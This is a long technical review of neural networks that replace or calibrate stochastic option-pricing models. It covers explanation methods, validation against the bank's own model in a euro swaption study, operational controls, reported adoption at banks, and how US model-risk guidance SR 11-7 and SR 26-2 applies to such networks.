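A retraining experiment gives better evidence of redundancy. It used only the shorter maturities on a rough Heston grid that ran from 0.6 to two years, which removed about 67% of the inputs. The retrained network's average surface error was 0.026 volatility points, compared with 0.041 for the full grid. Some of the gain may be chance variation between training runs, but the network clearly did not need the missing quotes. A bank could therefore leave out options that rarely trade. The result holds only for surfaces that rough Heston generated, and real long-dated quotes may contain information that the model cannot produce.

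The 2026 study by Brigo and colleagues found a different pattern of input importance for the same model. Their method, Hellinger-SHAP, applies Shapley values to a measure of how much a surface narrows the range of plausible values for each parameter. Strikes above the current price at medium and long maturities mattered most, and the information about the Hurst parameter H was spread across maturities. Ordinary SHAP on their ordinary inverse networks highlighted broadly similar regions, so the new measure does not explain the disagreement with Afzali and colleagues. The disagreement probably comes from the experimental design, because Brigo and his co-authors let H range from 0.05 to 0.45, far more widely than the other study, and spaced their strikes according to volatility and maturity. They state that their results depend on the chosen parameter ranges. A reviewer therefore cannot reject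 a rough Heston network just because its SHAP map differs from a published one.

### Sensible explanations and wrong prices

Shapley values contain no information about whether a network's output is correct. If every output is two volatility points too high, the average output is too high by the same amount, so the Shapley values are the same as they would be without the error.

Shapley values can still expose a problem that a test set misses. In the earlier Black-Scholes example, the networks ½x₁ + ½x₂, 2x₁ − x₂ and −x₁ + 2x₂ all had perfect test scores. Suppose the average quote is 20% and a surface has both quotes at 25%. The Shapley values are 2.5 and 2.5 for the first network, 10 and −5 for the second, and −5 and 10 for the third. The large opposite values show that the second and third networks depend heavily on the difference between the quotes and would react strongly if the quotes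 moved apart.

The explanation can detect this only because it mixes quotes from different surfaces, but this mixing is also its main technical weakness. Placing one quote from a turbulent day in an otherwise calm surface may create a combination that no stochastic model could produce. The network's outputs for such mixtures depend on how it extrapolates, so part of the explanation concerns inputs that will never occur. The Hellinger-SHAP method reduces this problem by taking the missing quotes from the 100 most similar surfaces, but according to the paper on the method, it does not remove it.

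Explanations also describe a network's behavior only on the surfaces chosen for them. The inverse-network studies used simulated surfaces from the training range, so their explanations do not show how the network would behave on later market dates or on surfaces that its stochastic model cannot fit.

Brini and colleagues (2025) applied SHAP to their market-trained networks for S&P 500 puts. Strike and time to maturity were among the most influential inputs, the volatility forecast also mattered, and a higher strike raised the predicted price, as it should for a put. A reviewer would find nothing wrong with this explanation, yet on later dates the same networks had errors far too large for quoting prices.

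## Checking a network against the model it replaces

A forward network can be tested by computing the same prices with the stochastic model and comparing them. This is a more direct test than explanations of a network's output, which cannot show that its prices are right. Most researchers make the comparison only on simulated examples, but in 2021 Büchel and colleagues ran a forward network alongside the production calibration of a large, unnamed bank.

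### The bank's calibration and the network

The bank used the Trolle-Schwartz model, in which the variance of interest rates moves at random. Let f(t, T) be the interest rate that the market sets at time t for a very short loan starting at time T. In the bank's version of the model,

df(t, T) = μ dt + (α₀ + α₁(T − t)) · e^(−γ(T − t)) · √v dW

dv = κ(θ − v) dt + σ√v dB

The absence of arbitrage fixes the drift μ, which leaves seven model parameters. κ is the speed at which the variance v returns to its long-run level θ, σ is the volatility of the variance, ρ is the correlation between the shocks dW and dB, and α₀, α₁ and γ set how the size of the rate shocks depends on how far ahead T lies. Every day the bank chose the seven values that minimised the sum of squared price errors, using a Levenberg-Marquardt optimiser that started from the previous day's values.

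The data cover 439 consecutive trading days from January 2019 to September 2020. About 800 euro swaptions had valid prices each day, with option maturities from one month to 20 years, swap lengths from one to 30 years, and strikes up to two percentage points either side of the current swap rate. There were more than 350,000 prices but only 439 parameter settings, far too few to train on. The researchers therefore kept the real prices for testing and simulated 12,000 trading days. For each simulated day, they drew the seven parameters uniformly from fixed ranges and picked a yield curve at random from about 3,700 historical curves in eight currencies, dated April 2018 to April 2020, and 20,000 artificial ones. Pricing 800 swaptions on each simulated day gave 9.6 million examples.

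The network takes 66 inputs: the seven parameters, 53 points of the yield curve, and a description of the swaption. It has 2,891,777 weights, about 500 times as many as Bayer and colleagues used for rough Bergomi. A smaller network with four layers of 200 units had a mean squared error ten times as large.

The paper used no special measures against overfitting. It argued that the formula's prices contain no random noise to fit, and the small gap between training and test errors supports this argument. The test set was not entirely new, though. If the yield curves were drawn with replacement, about a third of the test days would have shared their curve with a training day.

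### Two checks on real data

The first extra check feeds the network the parameters that the bank calibrated on each historical day, together with that day's yield curve, and compares the network's prices with those from the bank's formula. This is an "out-of-simulation" validation because neither the parameters nor the curves come from the generator that produced the training set. The days are split at the end of April 2020, and only data from before then helped to set the parameter ranges and the collection of curves.

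| Data | Root-mean-square error | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, training | 0.000352 | 0.000238 |
| Simulated, test | 0.000424 | 0.000245 |
| Real, January 2019 to April 2020 | 0.000724 | 0.000298 |
| Real, May to September 2020 | 0.000498 | 0.000265 |

Prices in the data run from 0 to 0.64, apparently as a fraction of the swap's principal. If so, an error of 0.0005 is 50,000 on a swap of 100 million.

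On real data, the root-mean-square error was 1.7 times the test error in the earlier period and 1.2 times in the later one. An ordinary held-out test would have missed both increases. In the earlier period the average absolute error rose by only 22%, so a few large errors caused most of the increase in root-mean-square error. The paper does not report where they fell. One likely place is the edge of the training range, because the bank's optimiser sometimes returned extreme parameter values. In mid-January 2020, for example, it returned a κ of 0.04, and a uniform draw between 0.005 and 3 puts only about 110 of the 9,600 training days at or below that value.

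The paper also does not break down its errors by type of swaption, and this omission matters more to a trading desk. A one-month option on a one-year swap, with the strike at the current rate and rates moving by about 0.3 percentage points a year, is worth roughly 0.00035 of the principal. The network's average error over all swaptions is three quarters of that value. Its errors on such cheap contracts are probably smaller than average, but readers cannot check this from the published figures.

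The second check, done after calibration, puts the parameters that the optimiser found using the network into the true formula and compares the resulting prices with the market. It is needed because the optimiser searches for the best fit, even when that fit comes from the network's errors. Suppose the market price is 10.00. Parameter set A has a true model price of 9.98 and a network price of 9.97, while set B has a true model price of 9.90 and a network price of 10.00. The optimiser will choose B because its network price matches the market exactly, although its true price is five times further from the market than A's. Repricing with the formula reveals this error and takes only one pricing run.

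### How the calibrations compared

These are the average daily mean squared errors against market prices:

| Period | Bank's calibration | Network calibration |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 to April 2020 | 0.00000136 | 0.00000129 |
| May to September 2020 | 0.00000161 | 0.00000163 |

The two columns are nearly equal, but the network column uses the network's own prices, so it may have the problem shown in the example above. The comparison that uses the true formula for both calibrations appears only as a chart of daily errors. The two lines in the chart stay close, and the network's parameters fit better in early 2019 and the summer of 2019, even though the bank's optimiser used the formula itself.

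The square root of the later errors is about 0.0013, compared with 0.0005 for the network's own error in the same months. Most of the gap to the market therefore came from the pricing model's misfit, which the bank already had before the network was introduced.

In March 2020 the errors of both calibrations jumped. The Trolle-Schwartz model could not reproduce market prices well whichever method chose its parameters. The gap between the two methods was also widest that month, although the authors judge it not significant. They give no separate figures for March.

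The network's calibration took about 30 seconds a day on eight processor cores. The bank's took roughly four times as long on 72 cores, so the network used about 36 times less processor time. The authors used the saving to replace the bank's local optimiser with differential evolution, a global method that keeps a population of candidate settings and combines them to produce new ones. Starting the search from the previous day's values made it about 50 times faster. Otherwise, each day would have taken around 25 minutes.

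The calibrated parameters also moved less from day to day. Between September 2019 and spring 2020 the bank's κ went from 2.11 to 0.04 and back up to 2.5, while the network calibration's κ drifted from about 1.5 to about 1.1 by the end of January. The paper presents this stability as an advantage of the whole framework, but it probably comes from the optimiser. The study did not include a test of differential evolution with the true formula, which would have separated the optimiser's effect from the network's.

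A cautious bank can use the network to speed up calibration without relying on its prices for the final parameters. In a further experiment, Levenberg-Marquardt started from the global optimiser's result, which cut the average number of pricing evaluations from 253 to 161 a day over the last five months of data. Both stages ran on the network, but a bank could run the second on its existing formula. The final parameters would then come from the exact model, and an inaccurate network would only slow the calibration.

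### What the study leaves untested

The evidence covers one model, one currency and 21 months. Euro interest rates were low or negative throughout and did not rise sharply. They returned to positive levels in 2022, so the comparison doesn't include market conditions like those that followed. The artificial training curves and those from other currencies may well include higher rates, but nobody checked the network's prices at those rates against a real calibration.

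March 2020 is also a weaker stress test than it looks, because the network had trained on yield curves from that month and its parameter ranges came from a period that included it. The unseen data, from May to September 2020, were calmer.

The bank's κ went as low as 0.0031, but the simulated values started at 0.005, so the network had to extrapolate in the first check on at least one day. This probably did little harm, because a shock to the variance takes 224 years to fade by half at the lower value and 139 years at the higher one, which makes hardly any difference over a 20-year option. Still, the range missed a value even though the bank's values were known, and a bank that sets ranges for a new model will have no such values to consult.

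The bank also had a fast and nearly exact formula, so both checks took little computing time. Under a model that needs simulation, each check takes as much computing time as the calculation the network was meant to avoid, and the results contain simulation noise.

### Which risks a network adds

In *Black-box model risk in finance*, published the same year, Cohen, Snow and Szpruch argue that a network used as a numerical tool adds little model risk, because a bank can verify its results by other methods. For example, if a network helps calibrate a classical model, the bank can reprice the calibration options by simulation and check whether the prices match. They contrast this with networks that learn prices or hedges from data, which combine the choice of model and its calibration in a single step that nobody can inspect.

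The risks they list for machine learning affect the three designs differently. A network can fit too closely, while a conventional model has few parameters and tends to fit too loosely. A network's output can also jump, while a conventional model's varies smoothly with its inputs. When markets change, a market-trained network may need new values for all its weights, rather than for the few parameters of a conventional model, and small changes in the data can then produce large changes in the network. A forward network avoids most of this last risk because the daily recalibration of the stochastic model absorbs the change, but its output can still jump, which shows up as bad Greeks.

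Competitors are a further risk. Cohen and his co-authors give the example of a pricing model that is trained separately for each strike and maturity and offers prices that others can arbitrage. They also describe a counterparty that reconstructs a model by repeatedly querying a pricing service. Conventional models have errors too, but a counterparty can use the copy to look for strikes where a network is wrong and trade only those.

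However, a fast network lets a bank use a more realistic model that was previously too slow. Total error falls if the new model reduces misfit by more than the network's approximation error adds. In the euro swaption study, misfit was larger than the approximation error, so such a gain was possible.

The argument that verification keeps the risk small holds only if someone does the verification. Repricing 800 swaptions once a day is easy. A bank that uses a network to value a whole book of exotic options under thousands of scenarios can check only a small fraction of the results, so the controls on the rest matter much more.

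### Controls in daily operation

The simplest control is to refuse any input outside the training range and send it to the slow model. For model parameters drawn independently from fixed ranges, a lower and an upper limit for each is enough. Yield curves need more, because each point can look normal while the combination is new. One standard measure is

d² = (x − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − m)

where x is the input, m the average of the training inputs and C their covariance matrix. In the earlier example, where σ and interest rates had a correlation of 0.9, a high σ with low rates, each two standard deviations from its average, gives a d of about 9, against about 2 if both were high. The control should refuse the first combination.

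Inside the training range, a bank can reprice a random sample of trades with the slow model. This finds common errors quickly, but finding rare ones can take a large sample. If the network fails badly on one trade in a thousand, a sample of 100 has about a 10% chance of including a failure, and a 95% chance requires about 3,000 trades. A bank can find rare failures much more efficiently by drawing most of the sample from trades where networks are known to struggle, such as those with short maturities, far strikes, barriers close to the current price or inputs near the edges of the training range.

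Where the slow model is a simulation, a cheaper check exists. *Pathwise CVA Regressions With Oversimulated Defaults* (2022) uses it for networks that estimate credit valuation adjustments, which are reductions in a derivative's value for the chance that the other party defaults. For each sampled input, the bank simulates only two independent payoffs, ξ₁ and ξ₂, and computes

(φ − ξ₁) · (φ − ξ₂)

where φ is the network's price. Each gap contains the network's error plus simulation noise. The two noises are independent and average zero, so over many samples the product averages to the squared error. If the true price is 10 and the network returns 11, the average is 1.

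Single products are extremely noisy and can be negative. If payoffs have a standard deviation of 15, it takes about 200,000 pairs to estimate a mean squared error of 1 to within 0.5. But the pairs can be spread over the whole training range, and their 400,000 paths are fewer than seven rough Bergomi surfaces needed in the 2019 experiment by Bayer and colleagues. The paper recommends the check as a quick safeguard before a bank uses a network's values in production, with a full simulation only periodically. The full simulation is still needed because an average squared error can hide large individual errors, and because any bias in the simulator affects both payoffs.

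*CVA Sensitivities, Hedging and Risk* (2024) gives an example of the check revealing a poor network. Adding 63 inputs to the original 35, so that the network could also give sensitivities, made it less accurate than a full simulation, and it predicted badly at one of the future dates. A linear regression was even worse.

A bank then has to decide how large an error is acceptable. Büchel and colleagues propose limits for deviations on individual transactions, which are possible for a forward network because each of its prices can be compared with a model price. The bid-ask spread is a natural benchmark for a single trade. A portfolio needs its own limit, since errors of the same sign add up. If 1,000 trades each have a typical error of 300 and the errors are independent, the total error is typically about 9,500. If the errors all have the same sign, the total is about 300,000. Errors of the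 same sign build up when a network slightly underprices a whole region of strikes and a desk trades mostly in one direction.

Running a conventional calibration in parallel guards against errors that the network's own tests miss. Hernandez suggested doing this occasionally, and Cohen and colleagues recommend treating conventional methods as controls and studying the days when the results diverge. Either method could be at fault on those days. In the swaption study, the bank's parameters sometimes jumped to extreme values while those from the network calibration stayed steady, and Büchel and colleagues suggest that the bank's optimiser may have stopped in a different local minimum.

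### When to retrain, and what to fall back on

Good triggers for retraining are measurable, such as calibrated parameters that land on the limit of their range, a rising share of refused inputs, or sampled errors that cross a threshold. Büchel and colleagues suggest adding newly observed yield curves to the training data and retraining frequently, which takes much less time than the first training. However, each retrained network is a new pricing function, so the bank should repeat every check before using it.

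Better training data can reduce how often a network needs retraining. In *Learning the Exact SABR Model*, Rensi, Rossi and Bianchetti (2025) trained a forward network on more than 200 million points simulated with SABR, a model of a single forward interest rate with random volatility. The data covered caps and floors (options on short-term interest rates) with maturities up to 30 years and strikes from −1.5% to 10%. The researchers simulated the rate relative to its starting level, which removes one parameter, so a general rise in rates affects the network only through a rescaled volatility. They report that the network works across business dates without retraining, and expect to need new training data only if the market regime changes.

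SABR networks are also harder to check, because banks usually use an approximate formula by Hagan and colleagues instead of the exact model. The formula loses accuracy at high volatility, long maturities and strikes far from the forward price, and it can allow arbitrage. Prices from a network trained on the exact model will differ most from the bank's existing system there, and a reviewer who assumes the existing system is correct will blame the network for the formula's errors. The right reference is a careful simulation of the exact model.

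The bank has to keep another way to produce prices in working order, in case a check fails. This fallback needs enough computing capacity for turbulent days, when inputs tend to leave the training range for many trades at once. If 10,000 trades each need a one-minute simulation, 100 machines take about an hour and 40 minutes. A bank that has given up its old capacity to save money has no fallback on such a day. Switching to the fallback also makes prices jump by the size of the network's error, so a desk can see a profit or loss that no market move caused.

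### An error estimate for each price

All these controls measure accuracy across many trades. A trader about to quote one exotic option would prefer an error estimate for that option, and some recent networks provide one.

In their 2026 study of rough Heston, Brigo and colleagues trained networks for exotic options with two outputs, a predicted log price μ and an error scale s. Training minimises the average of

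log s + (y − μ)² / (2s²)

where y is the logarithm of the simulated price. For an error of a given size, this expression is smallest when s equals that size. The network therefore learns to return a large s in regions where its prices tend to be wrong, and a small s where they tend to be right.

The network's extra output, an estimate of its own error scale, mattered most for barrier options. The intervals should contain the simulated price 95% of the time. With intervals that reflected only uncertainty about the rough Heston parameters, median coverage across barrier contracts was 78.8%. Adding the error scale raised it to 95.75%. For forward-start options and options on realized variance, coverage was above 94% without it.

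The median interval width was 2.2% of the price for barrier options and 1.7% for realized-variance options, but one in 20 realized-variance cases had a width above 18%. A trader who sees an interval that wide could run the full simulation before quoting. The network's error accounted for about 57% of the uncertainty in barrier prices but only 10% for options on realized variance, so a larger or better-trained pricing network would mainly help with barrier options.

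The weakness of this method is that a network also produces s. Outside the training range, s may be as wrong as the price, and may be small when it should be large. All the tests used surfaces simulated from rough Heston. Conformal prediction, which *Multi-Granularity Conformal Prediction for Reliable Neural-Operator Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates* (2026) applies to car design, can add intervals to any trained network using its errors on held-out cases, but the guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the held-out ones. Van den Berg's bound for GJR-GARCH prices does not require this resemblance, but it lacks a value for its constant.

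Another method makes the network's error harmless instead of estimating it. Cohen, Snow and Szpruch describe work by Sabate-Vidales and colleagues in which the network supplies a hedge and an ordinary simulation supplies the price:

price = average over paths of (payoff − gains from the network's hedge)

With zero interest rates, trading gains average zero under the model whatever the hedge, so a poor hedge makes the result noisier but leaves the average price correct. A good hedge cancels most of the randomness. If it cuts the standard deviation across paths from 15 to 1.5, the simulation needs 10,000 paths instead of a million for the same accuracy. The spread across paths also gives a valid standard error, even when the inputs are outside the training range. The method is slower than evaluating a network directly, so it suits single large trades better than a million scenario valuations.

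### Evidence of use at banks

Banks publish little about their pricing systems, and much of what is public comes from trade-press awards, software vendors and the banks' own staff. The clearest accounts are several years old.

| Bank | What the network does | Reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Scotiabank | Replicates the bank's own pricing models inside its system for valuation adjustments | In use since 2020 |
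| Danske Bank | Learns derivative values from sampled payoffs and sensitivities | Used by traders and risk managers in 2021, but not for official regulatory figures |
| Crédit Agricole CIB | Helps to decide when the holder should exercise an option, inside a simulation | In production since the second quarter of 2022, with use in accounting awaiting internal approval |
| Bank of Montreal | Prices structured notes | In development in 2021, after a pilot |

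Scotiabank's engine is the closest example to a forward network at scale. *Technology innovation of the year* (2021), an award article in Risk.net, reports that the software firm Riskfuel trains networks to replicate the bank's models, and that the networks covered Asian options (whose payoff depends on an average price) and barrier options. The article says the whole engine can perform 915 million valuations a second on a portfolio of 100,000 trades, but it gives no error figures.

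Another 2021 Risk.net article, *How XVA quants learned to stop worrying and trust the machine*, is the source for Danske Bank. It also reports that Barclays, Citi and HSBC were exploring networks for valuing derivatives, and that JP Morgan's quants had decided to look for other ways to speed up their valuation adjustments. Training a network can be a heavy burden for a bank with many different complex products. Finextra's *BMO uses AI for capital markets structured note pricing* is the source for Bank of Montreal.

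Crédit Agricole's network is used to decide when to exercise an option, which makes its errors easier to contain. *Quant house of the year* (2022) describes the method for options that the holder can exercise on several dates. At each date the network estimates the value of keeping the option, and the simulation exercises it if the immediate payoff is higher. A bad estimate leads to exercise at the wrong time. If the bank then prices the option on fresh paths, the price is too low on average, because no exercise rule can beat the best one. With a forward network, the direction of the error is not known in advance. The bank adopted the method mainly for its Greeks, which were more stable than those of the older regression method, so traders had to adjust their hedges less often.

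The accounts from 2025 and 2026 give less detail about individual banks. Risk.net's 2025 survey with the software vendor Murex, *Front office open to AI promise*, found that 65% of respondents were very positive or cautiously optimistic about such models, which measures interest. It adds that the models still need standard validation methods before they become mainstream. In *Pricing and analytics*, Murex says it has built neural networks into its pricing software for some complex instruments, but it does not name the banks that use them. *Deep Learning* (Fortune, 2025), a practitioner brief from the CFA Institute, states that deep learning now powers calibration and hedging engines, and asks for tests across market regimes and systems that an auditor can follow. BBVA has completed a pilot on exotic derivatives with Terra Quantum, according to Enterprise AI World's *Terra Quantum and BBVA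 Complete Pilot, Streamlining Pricing Tools with AI*.

Bank staff are also publishing research. The SABR paper has a co-author who works in risk management at Intesa Sanpaolo, but it proposes a framework for daily use and does not report that the bank has adopted it. On 4 December 2026, Risk.net published Vargas Lugo Cantu and Kuppinger (2026), *Two adventures in machine learning (or what is left to PDEs)*, on networks that replace numerical solvers for pricing equations. Risk.net's author page lists Vargas Lugo Cantu as head of the quant machine learning team at Bank Vontobel in Zurich. The bank presumably intends to use the team's work, but this evidence does not show that it does. None of the accounts from 2025 and 2026 names a bank that relies on a forward network for its official valuations, and none gives the errors of a network in live use.

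## How United States model-risk guidance applies

In 2019, Horvath and colleagues claimed that a forward network gives risk managers and regulators no more "headache" than the stochastic model it copies. Their main reason was that the network is only a "computational enhancement" of that model, so a bank's experience with the model stays useful and its risk-management libraries stay valid. They added that the bank can generate all the training data it needs, and that the method works for any model with a numerical pricer.

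The claim depends on a goal set in the same paper, that for every parameter setting the network's error should be of the same order as the error in the numerical method that produced its training prices. Published tests show this more convincingly for average errors than for the worst cases. Even if a network meets the goal, a bank still has work to do, because American supervisors have set out how it should establish that a model is reliable.

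### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

When Horvath and her co-authors wrote, the guidance in force was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve issued it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 all three agencies replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve published as SR 26-2. The OCC also withdrew the model-risk booklet in its handbook, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

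The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. It may also be relevant to smaller banks that have many complex models or activities outside traditional community banking, and a book of exotic options would probably meet either condition. The OCC's bulletin also covers the federal branches of foreign banks.

The agencies state that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that a bank will not receive supervisory criticism for failing to follow it. A footnote adds that they can still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) words this slightly differently, stating that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism. An examiner who finds that a bank never tested its pricing network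 near the edge of the training range would therefore have to argue that the practice was unsafe, and could not object on the ground that the bank ignored the guidance.

### Which networks count as models

The 2011 guidance defined a model as a quantitative method that applies "statistical, economic, financial, or mathematical theories, techniques, and assumptions" to turn data into estimates. The 2026 definition covers only "complex" methods and drops the words "mathematical", "techniques" and "assumptions". It excludes simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet calculations, and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind its design or use.

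A bank could try to use these changes to argue that a forward network is numerical mathematics and falls outside the definition. The network is also deterministic, because the same inputs always give the same price. Some networks are simple enough to fit in a spreadsheet. The 53-weight network that Brini and colleagues trained on S&P 500 puts needs only 44 multiplications per price.

That argument is weak, though, because the network's weights come from statistical fitting and the prices that a forward network imitates come from a financial theory. In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative AI (systems that produce content such as text) and agentic AI (systems that take actions on their own) as too new and fast-changing, but state that the guidance's principles apply to other AI models. A network that turns model parameters into option prices is neither generative nor agentic, so all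 three designs, in their ordinary form, fall within the guidance.

Some variants are harder to classify because the agencies do not define "generative". The inverse network of Brigo and colleagues produces a probability distribution from which the user draws many parameter settings, and a neural stochastic differential equation generates price paths. Statisticians would call both generative models. The agencies probably had chatbots and similar systems in mind, so a bank would be unwise to rely on the label to place a model outside the guidance. The agencies expect a bank's own risk management to determine the controls even for tools that the guidance does not cover.

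### A separate model or a new implementation

Neither version of the guidance settles whether a forward network is a separate model or just another way of computing an existing one. SR 11-7 supports both readings. It divides a model into input, processing and reporting components, and places numerical techniques and approximations in the processing component. On the second reading, replacing a simulator with a network changes one part of the rough Bergomi model, as switching to a faster simulation scheme would.

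But the 2011 text also recommends comparing a bank's pricing models with "alternative models that are more accurate or comprehensive" but too slow to run every day. In that comparison, the fast calculation and the slow one are separate models. The agencies were very unlikely to have had neural networks in mind in 2011, but a forward network relates to its simulator in the same way.

There are practical reasons to treat the network as separate. It has its own training data and design choices, and it can fail where the simulator works, for instance at a volatility above the training range. Retraining can also change its prices while the stochastic model stays the same. But a separate review can repeat theoretical work that validators have already done. It can also understate the risk, because a network that copies a model faithfully gets a low risk rating even if the model fits the market badly.

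The choice affects the inventory, which is the bank's list of its models and their uses. Suppose a bank uses rough Bergomi with one network for calibration, another for barrier options and a third for options on realized variance. A single entry for rough Bergomi would not show that the barrier network was retrained last month. If the model and the networks had four unconnected entries, readers could not see that a bias in a shared simulator would affect all three networks. The agencies describe an inventory as common industry practice and want it to contain enough information to understand risks individually and in aggregate. The bank could provide this with one entry for the stochastic model and a linked entry for each network that records its training range, simulator version, error limits and training date.

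Whether the network counts as an implementation or a separate model matters less for validation. If it is an implementation, the bank has changed an existing model, and validators test the changed part by comparing its prices, Greeks and behaviour near the edges of the training range with those of the stochastic model. If it is a separate model, they also have to assess its conceptual soundness, but for a forward network this mostly means making the same comparison.

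The other two designs are easier to classify. An inverse network replaces the optimiser and its output feeds into a pricing model, so a bank has good reason to list it separately and record which pricing models depend on it. A market-trained network doesn't implement an underlying model, and it counts as a model under any reading of the guidance.

Some banks buy their networks from outside firms, as Scotiabank did from Riskfuel. The agencies acknowledge that a vendor may not disclose its code, data or methods, but still consider it sound practice for the bank to understand the product's design, development data and performance. A forward network is easier to check than most vendor models, because the bank has the original model and can compute as many test prices as its computing capacity allows.

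### Inherent risk and materiality

In SR 26-2, the agencies separate a model's inherent risk from its materiality. Inherent risk depends on the model's assumptions, complexity, input quality and data constraints. Materiality depends on the model's purpose and on exposure, such as the size of the portfolio that relies on the model.

A forward network adds complexity and the assumption that the bank will use it only inside the training range, but no new assumption about how markets move. An inverse network also depends on market surfaces resembling its training surfaces. A market-trained network makes few explicit assumptions, but it can learn only from the prices that one market has produced, and the bank cannot generate more.

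A simple scoring system can therefore rank the designs wrongly. Counting either assumptions or weights favours the market-trained network. The euro swaption network of Büchel and colleagues has 2.9 million weights, about 55,000 times as many as the small S&P 500 network, but it could be checked against a nearly exact formula, while the small network was too inaccurate for quoting prices. The agencies do not prescribe a measure of complexity, and for these networks the difficulty of checking the output would be a better measure than size.

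Materiality depends on how a model is used, and a network that takes over a model's whole portfolio has the same exposure and purpose as the model it replaced. The agencies generally consider models riskier if they help to meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risk. In 2021, Danske Bank's traders and risk managers used its networks, though the bank did not use them for official regulatory figures. This would still count as a higher-risk purpose under the American test, because the networks helped to manage financial risk.

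If a bank judges a model immaterial, it may only need to identify the model, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. This suits a pilot. But people tend to find new uses for a fast network, because once it is built an extra million valuations take little computing time, so the bank should also monitor who is using it and for what.

### Validation of the three designs

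The agencies describe three components of validation: conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. They do not discuss option pricing in the 2026 text, so the table applies their headings to the three designs.

| | Forward network | Inverse network | Market-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | Theory for the stochastic model, and a comparison of the network with it | Theory for the stochastic model, and a comparison with an optimiser on surfaces the model cannot fit exactly | A comparison with a conventional model calibrated to the same day's quotes |
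| Outcomes analysis | Market prices, and hedging results for exotic options | The same, after repricing with the network's parameters | Market prices and hedging results on later dates |
| Monitoring | Inputs close to the edge of the training range | Repricing errors and unfamiliar surfaces | Errors in each new period, and the fit after each retraining |

#### Conceptual soundness

The new guidance accommodates neural networks most in its treatment of a model's theory. In 2011 the agencies generally wanted published research and sound industry practice to support the theory. In 2026 they accept that evaluating the theory may matter for some models, while "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for others.

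Of the two alternatives, comparison with another model is more informative than interpretability. Shapley values for the S&P 500 networks looked sensible even though the prices were far too inaccurate for quoting. A bank that relied on interpretability alone could follow the wording of the guidance and learn nothing about accuracy. For a market-trained network, a bank has to rely mainly on comparison with a model stronger than Black-Scholes with a volatility from past returns.

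Comparing a forward network with reference prices can give too much reassurance if those prices come from the simulator used for training. The Federal Reserve and OCC warned in 2011 that a close match with a benchmark could give a bank "a false degree of comfort", but the 2026 text does not include this warning.

#### Outcomes analysis

Outcomes analysis compares a model's output with real-world results. The stochastic model's price is not a real-world result, so a forward network that matches it perfectly has passed a benchmark test but not an outcomes test. In the earlier example with a market price of 10.00, the gap is 0.01 in benchmarking and 0.08 in outcomes analysis. A bank needs both figures, because the larger gap alone could lead it to retrain a network that works well instead of addressing the problem in the stochastic model.

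Exotic options often have no market price to check a model against, which leaves hedging results as the check. In SR 11-7, the agencies pointed out that unexplained swings in trading profits and losses can indicate that a bank is measuring hedging and pricing relationships poorly. A network with accurate prices but inaccurate Greeks would produce such swings.

The 2011 guidance also described a parallel test for an adjusted model, in which the bank compares the old and new versions with realized outcomes. If the new version does no better, the developers probably have more work to do. Taken literally, this test does not suit a forward network, which is meant to match the old model at greater speed, not to fit the market better. In the euro swaption study, the average squared error between May and September 2020 was about 1% higher for the network calibration than for the bank's own. A better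 test is whether the network's error exceeds the old model's by more than a limit set in advance.

The most relevant omission from SR 26-2 is the agencies' 2011 statement that good performance on held-out data is an important part of development but no substitute for back-testing, which uses a period that played no part in development. Most published accuracy figures for forward and inverse networks come from held-out simulated examples, so they would not have counted as back-tests. SR 26-2 lists out-of-sample and out-of-time tests together as examples of what testing may include, without explaining the difference, though a bank can still insist on it.

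#### Monitoring and retraining

The old guidance called for a review of each model at least once a year. Hernandez's inverse network may have started to deteriorate after only six months, so an annual review could have come months too late. The new guidance sets no fixed interval, and the frequency of monitoring can depend on the model, the data and materiality. A bank that takes this seriously should check an inverse network more than once a year, but the same wording would also let a bank check it less often.

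Retraining a neural network produces a new pricing function. By contrast, a desk recalibrates the Heston model every morning by choosing five parameters, and nobody regards the result as a new model. SR 11-7 required validation of material changes but did not mention retraining. In SR 26-2, the agencies list "recalibration" and "redevelopment" as separate remedies for poor performance, but retraining a network trained on market data is both.

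Fully validating a network after every retraining would be slow, and impossible for a bank that retrains weekly. It is more practical to validate the retraining procedure once, with automatic limits that each new version must meet before use. In the S&P 500 study by Brini and colleagues, a limit on training error alone would have excluded most of the failed networks.

A jump in volatility can push calibrated parameters outside the training range, and a bank may then retrain the network overnight on a wider range, leaving little time for validation. SR 26-2 allows a bank to use a model before validation is complete if there is an urgent business need, provided that the bank informs those affected and considers controls such as limits on use. The bank could, for example, use the new network to price vanilla options the next morning and keep exotic options on the slow model until the checks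 are done.

### Approximations and extreme inputs

For a forward network, the largest difference between the two texts is that the agencies dropped SR 11-7's passages on approximations. In those passages, they named approximations as a possible source of model risk, because a shortcut for a complicated problem can make the output unreliable. They also wanted developers to explain numerical techniques and approximations in detail, including their merits and limitations. These passages applied directly to a forward network, which is entirely an approximation.

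The guidance also covered the testing of inputs. Developers were to test extreme values, including scenarios outside the ordinarily expected range, to find where a model stopped working well. Validators were to check whether small changes in input caused large changes in output, which in a pricing network would reveal unstable Greeks. They could also vary several inputs at once to find unexpected interactions, a test that matters most for a network that takes a yield curve as input. If a model worked well only for certain input ranges, the bank was to watch for situations that approached or exceeded them. For a pricing network, this means checking whether inputs are near or outside the training range.

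The 2026 guidance does not mention approximations or extreme inputs. Its closest passages cover, in general terms, assessing a model's limitations and the added risk of using a model beyond its intended purpose. A bank can deduce the tests in the 2011 guidance from these passages, but only if it knows they are needed. Many large banks probably still have internal policies based on the 2011 wording, and the new guidance does not require them to drop the tests.

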